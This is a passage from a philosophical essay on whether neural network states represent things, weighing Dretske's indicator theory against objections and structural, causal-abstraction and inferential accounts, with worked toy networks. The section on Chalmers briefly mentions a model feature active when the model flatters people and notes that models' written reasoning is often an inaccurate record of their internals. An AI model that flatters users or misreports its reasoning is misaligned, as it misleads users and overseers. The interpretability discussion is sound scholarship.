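| After training, with frozen weights | x₂ | 1 and 0 | x₂ |

Unit 1 loses all its influence if the swap happens before training, so what the unit indicates does affect the wiring. This is Dretske's answer to the soprano example. He calls indication a structuring cause, meaning that it is part of the reason the unit drives the output at all. But a swap after training doesn't change the weights, and the output follows whatever unit 1 now carries. Most objections to Dretske start from this difference.

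### Past correlation and present content

*Dretske and His Critics* (1991) collects essays by Jaegwon Kim, Terence Horgan, Daniel Dennett and others, each with a reply from Dretske. Kim's essay, *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, begins with the thesis that reasons explain behaviour by causing it. Kim uses the term "explanatory exclusion" for the worry that a complete biological account leaves reasons with nothing to explain.

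Dretske responded that beliefs explain the link between C and M. Ludwig, citing Kim, objects that neurophysiology can explain this link as well. Similarly, with a complete log of a network's training, we could explain every weight as a sum of small updates without referring to dogs.

According to Ludwig, Dretske conceded in the 1991 replies that *Explaining Behavior* had not clearly separated the exclusion problem from the problem of how content can matter to what happens inside a system when that content depends on relations to things outside it. Dretske agreed that the theory should mainly address the second problem. Ludwig finds this awkward because, in the book, Dretske made content depend on outside relations mainly to solve the exclusion problem.

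Still, Dretske's theory does well on the second problem when applied to networks. The log records that a unit's activation and its error signal kept rising on the same examples, but not why, so from the log alone the pattern could only be a coincidence. The two rose together because dogs were in front of the cameras and annotators recognised them.

That explanation appeals to a correlation with dogs, however, and Ludwig argues that a correlation is all it ever appeals to. On Dretske's theory, C represents something only once it has gained control of M because of what it indicates. By then C already causes M, so the fact that C represents something comes too late to explain why. Training in small steps does not help. In the example without a swap, the outgoing weight of unit 1 goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, following the rule

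Δv = 0.5 × (1 − v)

Even if the unit has a function after the first step, that function does not explain the second step, because the rule does not depend on the unit's function. The second step would be the same size if someone had set the weight to 0.5 by hand.

Ludwig poses a dilemma. If "C represents dogs" means that C gained control because it indicated dogs, the statement reports an explanation, and what it reports cannot also be the cause cited in that explanation. If it means only that C indicated dogs in the past, that past indication could be a cause, but then nearly everything would represent something.

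Dretske answered at a meeting in 1991 that representational properties work as pointers to the properties that were the causes. Ludwig asks why we wouldn't just mention those properties directly. One reason is that the pointer can help us find them. When we call a mark on someone's skin a scar, we mean that a wound left it there. Being a scar did not cause the mark, but the word helps a doctor find what did. "This unit represents dogs" can be informative in the same way. But this falls short of what Dretske demanded in 1989, because the meaning itself is still not a cause.

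Critics also complained that Dretske had explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not what meaning contributes on a single occasion. Dretske held that a question about an agent's reasons always asks for a structuring cause. If a duke stands because the queen has come in, her entrance triggers the movement, and his reasons explain why the belief that she has entered makes him stand. The critics are right that content contributes nothing further to a single output of a frozen network, because the output depends on the activation and the weight, whatever the activation was recruited to indicate (see the last row of the table).

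Like Swampman, the accidental network lacks the history that Dretske's theory requires, yet its outputs match the trained network's. In the blog post *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson concludes that a concept's causal history adds no causal powers to the neural states that underlie it. Jacobson compares content to a birthday cake's status as the perfect gift. If the cake gives its recipient a rash, the cause is its ingredients and not that status, which depends on the cake's place in a social setting.

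Jacobson allows that such facts may still have explanatory power, and here they do. Although both networks label a particular photograph "dog" for the same reason, training explains why the trained network's file contains a unit that responds to dogs and also raises the score for "dog". The accidental network has such a unit only by luck.

### Are learned indicators only relays?

The philosopher William Ramsey granted much more to Dretske than Ludwig did but still objected. He asked why a state should be called a representation, even if it gained control of an output because it indicates something. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the question with an imaginary physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. An account of the kidney's tubules and hormones might explain the filtering well without showing what is representational about it.

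In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argues that a theory that mentions representations has to show that something in the system functions as one. He calls this the job description challenge. As Morgan summarises it, Ramsey draws three requirements from ordinary usage: a representation is about something, it can misrepresent, and its content is relevant to what it causes. For example, whether someone greets a visitor can depend on whether they represent the visitor as a friend or an enemy.

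In the book, Ramsey targets what he calls receptors, internal states that respond reliably to some condition and set off a response. Hidden units that detect features are standard examples. Ramsey argues that they are causal relays. A gun's firing pin also responds reliably to the trigger and sets off a response, and designers put it there because it does this. *Representation Re-construed*, which defends receptors, agrees that calling things like firing pins representations would be absurd.

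In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares representation to the solid spheres that Ptolemy's astronomy needed to keep the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus made the Earth turn instead, so the spheres were no longer needed, but astronomers went on believing in them for decades. Ramsey thinks that representation helped explain the mind in older theories, which described it as a computer manipulating symbols, and that neural-network theorists kept the word after it had stopped explaining anything. By 2017, Yetman reports, Ramsey was complaining that the representational theory of mind was turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

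Ramsey accepts that some internal states are representations. If an animal finds its way around a town by consulting an internal model that shares the town's structure, the model stands in for the town. He objects to counting receptors as representations, because inside a brain or a network they do only what similar parts do in a thermostat.

Some defenders accept the comparison but reject the conclusion. Artiga argues that many detectors in animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations, and discusses a plant that shuts its leaves on spiders when they touch its trigger hairs. *Representation Re-construed* instead adds the condition that scientists ascribe receptor representations only to systems they think of as organisms. This condition excludes the firing pin and matches how biologists talk. But it also makes a dog detector's status as a representation depend on whether people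 regard the network as something like an organism, which does little to explain what the detector does.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, gives the fullest reply on behalf of learned indicators. Part of it concerns the form of Ramsey's argument. Electrostatic forces operate everywhere, and they also operate when a cell copies its DNA, but no one infers that molecular biology has no real subject matter. So the fact that indication occurs throughout nature does not prevent it from doing something special in a mind. Rupert proposes that an indicator becomes a mental representation when three conditions hold:

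- It belongs to a larger system whose parts together produce intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to direct behaviour towards the very thing that it tracks.
- It owes its role to a distinctively cognitive process, such as backpropagation.

Rupert's best example is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges at one angle. The cell can contribute to different actions rather than simply triggering one. Detecting edges helps the brain recognise a table, and the person can then put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders.

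The condition about backpropagation is less convincing. Backpropagation could train a single hidden unit to switch on a heater when a room gets cold, and the result would be a thermostat. The edge detector differs from a thermostat because of what surrounds it, not how it was trained. Ward (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting states that direct behaviour as representations only if they can be decoupled from particular behaviours.

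By this measure, networks contain both kinds of state. If a unit's only effect is to raise the score for "dog", Ramsey could call it a relay, and that description leaves out very little. The Othello network's record of who owns a disc has no fixed response attached to it, because which moves the disc's owner makes legal or illegal depends on the rest of the board.

The Othello record also looks like one of the internal models that Ramsey accepts, which supports Morgan's reply. Morgan argues that every receptor is a structural model, and every structural model a receptor, once we define both notions properly. This removes Ramsey's reason for accepting one and rejecting the other. It does not show that either is a mark of a mind, because Morgan finds structural models in plants too.

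### What a list of weights leaves out

Ludwig ends with an everyday example of two compatible explanations. A computer stays on a desk because the desk is solid, and also because of electrostatic forces between the two surfaces. The desk's microscopic structure accounts for its solidity, so both explanations can be true. If a network's weights account for content in a similar way, content can explain the network's behaviour without being an extra cause.

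What a state represents would still have to add something to an explanation of what the network does. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder whatever obstacles people put in its way. Each successful route has a different physical explanation, but if the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers them all.

Causal abstraction makes this idea exact. It is a relation between a detailed system, such as a network, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines it by interventions. One first matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of activations in the network, with a rule for translating their values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and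 then running the algorithm:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

The paper's example comes from animal psychology. An animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not learned it. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

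A cut-down version of the paper's network shows how the definition works. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and f turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = f(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = f(x₄ − x₃)
p = h₁ + h₂, q = h₃ + h₄
y = f(p − q) + f(q − p)

The network's answer is "alike" when y is 0. The translation rule for the first pair is that it "matches" if h₁ and h₂ are equal and "differs" otherwise, and the rule for h₃ and h₄ is the same. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1:

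| Change to the network | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Algorithm: first pair | Algorithm: second pair | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | Matches | Differs | Not alike |
| Set h₃, h₄ to 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Matches | Matches | Alike |
| Set h₃, h₄ to 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | Matches | Differs | Not alike |
| Set h₁, h₂ to 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Differs | Differs | Alike |

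The network and the algorithm agree in every row. In the third row, two activations change but the answer stays the same, because both patterns mean "differs". This follows from the weights but isn't obvious from them, and no one would notice it by reading the weights of a network that has billions. According to the paper, h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the second pair matches, if the inputs and the output already have content.

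### New inputs and patterned errors

Knowing a network's algorithm also lets us predict its output on inputs that no one has tried. If the small network compares pairs, it should also work on numbers other than 0 and 1. Given 5, 2, 1, 0, both pairs differ, so the right answer is "alike". But p is 3 and q is 1, so y is 2 and the network outputs "not alike". This is because p tracks how far apart the first two numbers are, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

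This corrected description explains the network's errors as well as its successes. The network fails exactly when both pairs differ by unequal amounts. The paper recommends the same reasoning for children. If a child judges shapes and faces correctly but fails with arrows, the child's internal state at best represents sameness within a limited range.

Researchers have used such descriptions to predict how real models behave. The paper cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict the model's answers to variants of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variants gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tended to be right when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used.

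Any error a network makes can be redescribed as correct behavior. If a network departs from the comparison algorithm on just one pair, a second algorithm that includes that exception would fit the network perfectly, and nothing would count as a mistake. The paper responds that the simpler algorithm may predict more. Rupert makes the same point about a man who greets a stranger, Tom, with "Hi, John". A theory could assign the content "John or Tom" to the state that caused the greeting. That theory would fit the greetings so far slightly better, but it would probably do worse on new ones, as statistical models do when they fit the noise in their data.

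This gives the disjunction problem a practical answer, but it means that whether a state misrepresents depends partly on which description people find more useful for prediction. Dretske wanted misrepresentation to be a fact about the system itself.

### What differently wired networks share

Networks trained to solve the comparison task are not laid out as neatly as the hand-built one. In a 2024 study that the paper describes, Geiger and colleagues could not match the algorithm's variables to any groups of hidden units in a trained network. They found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer's state space. Two networks could therefore run the same algorithm along different directions, even with no weights in common. In Shea's account of success on new inputs, clusters were what such networks shared.

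Allowing rotations raises the question of what else to allow. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Saying that a network implements a particular algorithm could then be uninformative. In practice, however, they found the required translations very hard to learn, even when they knew such translations existed.

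The paper illustrates the problem with a small circuit that compares the first pair but gets its final answer from all four inputs at once, as if from a table. No part of the circuit compares the second pair. But the final answer and the result of the first comparison together determine whether the second pair matches, so under a suitable translation, the circuit counts as running the comparison algorithm. If arrows replaced the faces in the second pair, the circuit would have no comparison to reuse.

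The paper accepts that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense but denies that this explains much. A good explanation uses vehicles that are native to how the system works, so that new inputs reach them in the right way. This response is better than banning complicated translations, because some networks use curved or other nonlinear codes. But it means that a successful intervention is only initial evidence for a representation. The evidence becomes strong when the same translation also works for inputs that weren't used to find it.

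None of this depends on a network's history, so it holds for both the accidental network and the trained one. The content that helps predict behaviour is therefore the content a state has through its present use, and Dretske's theory needs to identify something else that training explains.

What a state represents most plausibly explains the similarities between networks. When two trained networks run the same algorithm using different directions in activation space, each network's weights explain its own outputs but not why the other network turned out the same way. They turned out the same way because both received feedback that favoured states indicating whether a pair matched, and on Dretske's theory those states get their content from that fact.

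## What do indicator theories leave out?

A dog in a photograph affects a network's input, so a hidden state can come to correlate with dogs. But people also think about unicorns, negative numbers and next year's holiday, and language models write about all of these. If a state represents only what it learned to indicate, it is hard to see how it could represent something that does not exist or cannot cause anything. Lockery and Stich doubted that Dretske's theory could explain even ordinary human beliefs.

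### Things that are not there

In a row of falling dominoes, the second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third. But we need to mention only the second tile to explain why the third falls. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) conclude that a state represents something only if it can also occur in that thing's absence, as when someone remembers a snake, imagines one or mistakes a rope for one.

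Dretske's theory can explain how someone mistakes a rope for a snake, because the internal state C can occur without the condition it indicates, F, once learning is over. But under the theory every such case is an error, and someone who remembers or imagines a snake has made no mistake.

Indicator theories can account for representations of past and future events. Suppose a light flashes at step 1 and a network must respond at step 3. A unit that adds each new input to its previous activation will still be at 1 after the light goes off, and training can recruit it because it indicates the earlier flash. A state can also indicate a future event, as a barometer indicates a coming storm.

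Language models are a harder case because people often use words for things that are absent, possible or fictional, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose that 10% of all writers have a dog nearby, and so do 10% of the writers whose passages activate a model's "dog" state. The state then carries no information about whether a dog is near the writer, though it may indicate perfectly that the passage is about dogs. But what a passage is about depends on what the writer's words mean, so this indicator does too, and the dispute over text-trained models arises again.

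Unicorns are a harder case because the probability of a unicorn is always zero, so no state can raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first is that a law could connect unicorns with thoughts of unicorns even if there are no unicorns. This fails for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in, because laws relate properties and Vulcan would be an individual. The second reply is that the thought of a unicorn is made up of representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them.

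A photograph sorter could work partly as the second reply describes. Suppose it has learned a horse detector and a horn detector from pictures of horses and goats, each with an activation of 0 or 1. A later unit computes f(horse + horn − 1), so it is active only when both detectors are. This unit would respond to a painting of a unicorn even if the training set contained no unicorns. But it would also respond to a horse standing beside a goat, because it does not represent the relation between the horse and the horn.

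### Addition and negation

Addition and negation are abstract objects, so they cannot cause a state in anyone's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually accept this and present their theories as sufficient conditions for meaning, not necessary ones. Mathematical and logical terms would then get their meaning in some other way.

The results of these operations are less of a problem. If two units count the apples in two bowls, a third unit that adds their activations indicates the total. If d is 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, f(1 − d) indicates that there is no dog. Training could recruit either state in the usual way, but neither state represents addition or negation itself.

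Suppose that a network has to judge whether sentences are true, and that one of its units detects the word "not":

| Claim without "not" | Does the sentence contain "not"? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | No | True |
| True | Yes | False |
| False | No | False |
| False | Yes | True |

If the four cases are equally common, the right answer is "true" half the time, with or without "not". The "not" unit's activation is therefore uncorrelated with the answer, and a direct connection from it to the output would not grow on average. As with the colours of Othello discs, the network needs hidden units that respond to combinations, such as "not" applied to a true claim. Training can recruit these units because each one indicates the right answer, and the "not" unit gains its influence through them.

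The "not" unit indicates that the word "not" is in the sentence, and on Dretske's rule that is all it represents. But the network uses the unit to reverse the answer, whatever the claim is about. If the unit represents negation, it does so because of this effect and not because of anything it indicates.

### Whole propositions

Most interpretability research looks for features or concepts, such as "dog", rather than propositions, such as "the dog is asleep", which can be true or false. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding an AI system requires finding the propositions it represents and its attitudes towards them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

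The same concepts can also combine in different ways. "Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in France" contains the same names and countries as "Greg lives in France and Ana lives in Italy", so a list of active concepts would not distinguish the two sentences. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on how language models represent such pairs. The activations for a person and that person's country share values in a "binding subspace". Feng and colleagues use one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country.

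In a simplified version, the model gives each item a number, and items that belong together share it:

| Text | Greg | Ana | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg lives in Italy, Ana in France | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Greg lives in France, Ana in Italy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Greg lives in Italy, Ana in France | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Greg lives in France, Ana in Italy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the four rows are equally common, a 1 on "Italy" gives no information about who lives there, but a match between the numbers for "Greg" and "Italy" guarantees that the text puts Greg in Italy. An indicator theory can accommodate this by letting C be a relation between two activations. Training could recruit the match because of what it indicates, and a similar match could distinguish a unicorn from a horse beside a goat.

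Attitudes are a separate problem. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. In a network that controls a heater, one unit could hold the reading and another the setting, with the output

heating = f(setting − reading)

Both activations stand for temperatures, but raising the reading reduces the heating and raising the setting increases it. Only the reading indicates how warm the room is, and a cold room doesn't make the setting wrong. Dretske would have expected this difference, since he gave beliefs and desires different roles in learning. But an indicator theory alone cannot explain what makes the setting a goal. Chalmers cites a principle about use, on which, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

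This also helps with memory and imagination. If someone can believe, remember or merely suppose that there is a snake, the same content can occur in states with different roles, and only the belief is mistaken when there is no snake.

The ideal result of propositional interpretability would be a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. According to Chalmers, current methods fall well short of this:

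- **Sparse autoencoders** could produce a log of concepts, but not of how they combine. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Some may not even stand for concepts. A "sycophancy" unit is active when the model flatters people, which it could do without having the idea of flattery.
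- **Probes** can test for a proposition, but only if researchers already know when it is true. They suit beliefs better than goals.
- **Written reasoning** from a model is already in sentences and may mention goals, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of what happens inside.

### Relations that mirror the world

Each dot on a road map tells a driver very little. The map is useful because the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. Structural accounts of representation generalise this idea. Let V be a relation between internal states and H a relation between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some mapping m pairs the states with the things so that, for any states a and b,

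V(a, b) if and only if H(m(a), m(b))

V and H can be different relations. For example, stronger connections between brain cells could correspond to shorter distances between places. Artiga (2026) quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's 2018 remark that there is "an emerging consensus" in favour of structural accounts in cognitive science.

A network could use such a correspondence to plan journeys. Suppose it has one unit for each town, and two units are connected whenever a road joins their towns directly. To plan a trip, the network activates the destination's unit, and the activity spreads by one connection per step. The first neighbour of the starting town to become active lies on a shortest route. This method works because the connections match the roads. Correlations between each unit's activity and being in its town do not explain why it works, even if they are perfect.

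In opposition to indicator theories, Cummins (1996) argues in *Representations, targets, and attitudes* that a representation's content is intrinsic, so it does not depend on how a system uses the representation. According to Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, isomorphism, an exact structural correspondence, determines content in this theory, while function determines the target, which is what the system is supposed to be representing at the time. An error is a mismatch between content and target. If a driver in Rome unfolds a map of Paris, the map still represents Paris, and the mistake is to apply it to Rome.

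*More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, distinguishes forced errors from unforced ones. An error is forced when the system has no correct representation available, and unforced when it has one but uses another. If a hidden unit turns every negative sum into zero, a network that relies on it alone cannot distinguish −1 degree from −20 degrees, so some of its errors are forced. Avoiding them would require changing the unit itself, not just making better use of its activation.

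Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie applied the idea of resemblance to neural networks. In *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, a thesis they supervised, Simms (2004) calls their approach "weight state semantics", because the resemblance is between the connection weights and the world. One clear advantage is that all the weights are present at once, whereas the activations for two towns may never occur together. Simms argues that states that don't resemble anything are better for representing abstract properties, combining with other states and keeping track of things as they change. The name "Greg", for instance, can refer to the same person from birth to old age partly because it doesn't depend on what he looks like.

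The main objection is that structural correspondences are even more common than correlations. Three hidden units with activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond in order to Cairo, Rome and Paris from south to north, and also to Mercury, Venus and Earth by distance from the Sun. If V can be any relation, one can map the units to the cities in any of six ways and then define a V that fits.

Shea's solution is to count only correspondences that the system exploits. His main example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to move, the cells can fire in sequences that match routes, and the rat seems to use these sequences to choose a short route. Similar honeybee dances also stand for similar directions, but this correspondence doesn't count, because a bee that follows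 one dance never compares it with another, so the relation between dances doesn't affect where it flies.

Cummins cannot adopt this solution without giving up the claim that content is independent of use. The target could determine which correspondence is relevant, but the three activations would still represent the cities, the planets and countless other things. It seems better to say that use helps determine content.

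### Do language models exploit such a correspondence?

Williams applies two tests to a proposed structural representation. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal states. Brain cells might differ slightly in colour in a way that happens to mirror something important, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the world. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match distances between asteroids, but the match would not help the frog catch flies.

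Many of the findings Williams surveys show only that a correspondence exists. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in larger models along which activations vary with the dates of events or the positions of places. But the way people use "turquoise" and "navy" may reflect how similar the colours are, so the models might be exploiting a correspondence with word use and matching the colours only as a side effect.

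A 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick comes closer to passing the first test. When a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking.

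Williams extends this result by speculating that the model works out the difference between "France" and "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". With invented coordinates, if France is at (2, 1) and Paris is at (2, 4), the difference is (0, 3), and adding it to Poland at (6, 1) gives Warsaw at (6, 4). The model would then be using a relation between its states. However, the experiment does not rule out that the added vector is a fixed instruction to name the capital, which would have the same effects without any comparison between France and Paris.

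The second test requires knowing what counts as success, which could be predicting the most likely next word or giving the true answer. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word but would no longer be true. Williams uses likelihood as the standard for models trained only to predict text, and truth for models fine-tuned on ratings of truthfulness. Even a model trained only to predict text might track the real capitals. For example, it could imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the right answer and changing it.

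Williams proposes an experiment to find out which structure a model exploits. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of the model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit word statistics more closely, and see which change helps more. The experiment requires cases where the two structures differ. Australia is probably one, since people may well mention it more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

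Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023. When they pushed two models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams objects that they scored the answers by truth, although the models had learned only to predict text, and that they did not test the rival structure. The first objection may matter little, because a city's true country is usually also the most likely word. The second is more serious, because disturbing the word statistics might have done just as much damage.

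### Meaning from inference

Inferential accounts, also known as conceptual role semantics, hold that a state's content depends on the transitions it takes part in. Cummins rejects these accounts but illustrates their appeal with an example. Someone who could not infer from President McKinley's assassination that he was dead would not seem to have the concept of assassination. The "not" unit is a candidate for representing negation because of how it changes the answer, so it fits this idea well.

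According to Chalmers, information seems to work well for perception, as with cells that respond to edges at a particular angle. It works less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, for which use is a better guide. But use often leaves content indeterminate. A network trained only on sums below 100 fits addition, but also a rule that matches addition below 100 and always gives 5 above it. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a puzzle of this kind famous in 1982. Testing the network on larger sums shows what it does, but not whether an unexpected answer is a mistake about addition or a correct application of some other rule.

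Inferential accounts give interpretability researchers a demanding test. Chalmers describes a method by Meng and colleagues for finding the activations behind "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a language model. They changed a middle layer so that the model said "Rome" instead, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make both inferences, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

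The standard objection to these accounts is that they make content too fragile. If a state's meaning depends on all its connections, learning one new fact changes the meaning of everything, and two people who disagree about anything share no beliefs. The problem looks worse in a network, where one update can slightly alter thousands of transitions. A defender could say that only some transitions fix meaning, but few philosophers think anyone can tell which ones. Cummins thinks one can avoid the objection by separating a system's beliefs from its fixed architecture. This would be hard in a network, because the same weights store what it has learned and determine how it processes new inputs.

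Cummins has a different objection, which he also applies to causal theories. A field mouse may do better with a fast detector that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slower, more accurate one. A theory that defines accuracy by what works would miss that what works best is not always most accurate. This is a good objection to crude theories of use, but not to Dretske's or Millikan's. The mouse's state helped it survive because hawks were sometimes there. On either theory, the state can therefore represent hawks and be wrong about every crow, even if the mouse is better off with the fast detector.

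### What learned indicators can be combined into

Cummins's theory is a rival to Dretske's, because it denies that use or causal role determines content. Most of the other accounts can supplement Dretske's. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly appeal to both information and use. Shea's varitel semantics accommodates both correlation and structure. In the rat, correlations determine which place each cell represents, while the connections between cells represent which places are close together.

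An indicator theory can account for any fixed combination of features. Let d be 1 when there is a dog and l be 1 when there is a lead, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then f(d + l − 1) indicates a dog on a lead, and f(d − l) indicates a dog without one. Both are ordinary indicators, and training can recruit either of them.

But a language model can also process combinations absent from its training data, such as "the purple dog on the Moon is not wearing a lead". Training could not have recruited a state to indicate that situation. A state that represented it would have to get its content from the parts and how they combine, and the two dog units show that the same parts can combine differently. The difference lies in the weights, which have effects but do not indicate anything about a particular picture. Dretske's style of explanation still partly applies. Training kept the weights that make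 "not" reverse an answer because the reversed answers were right. This gives those weights the function of transforming contents rather than indicating a feature.

Structure can also give a unit content when the unit has never indicated anything. Shea imagines adding a cell to the rat's map that does not respond to any location. The cell would still represent a place because of its connections to other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map can stand for a particular town. Someone could similarly add a unit to the route-planning network for a town that has never sent it any signals. On Dretske's rule this unit has no content, because it has never indicated anything. But the network will send someone the wrong way if the unit's connections do not match the roads to that town.
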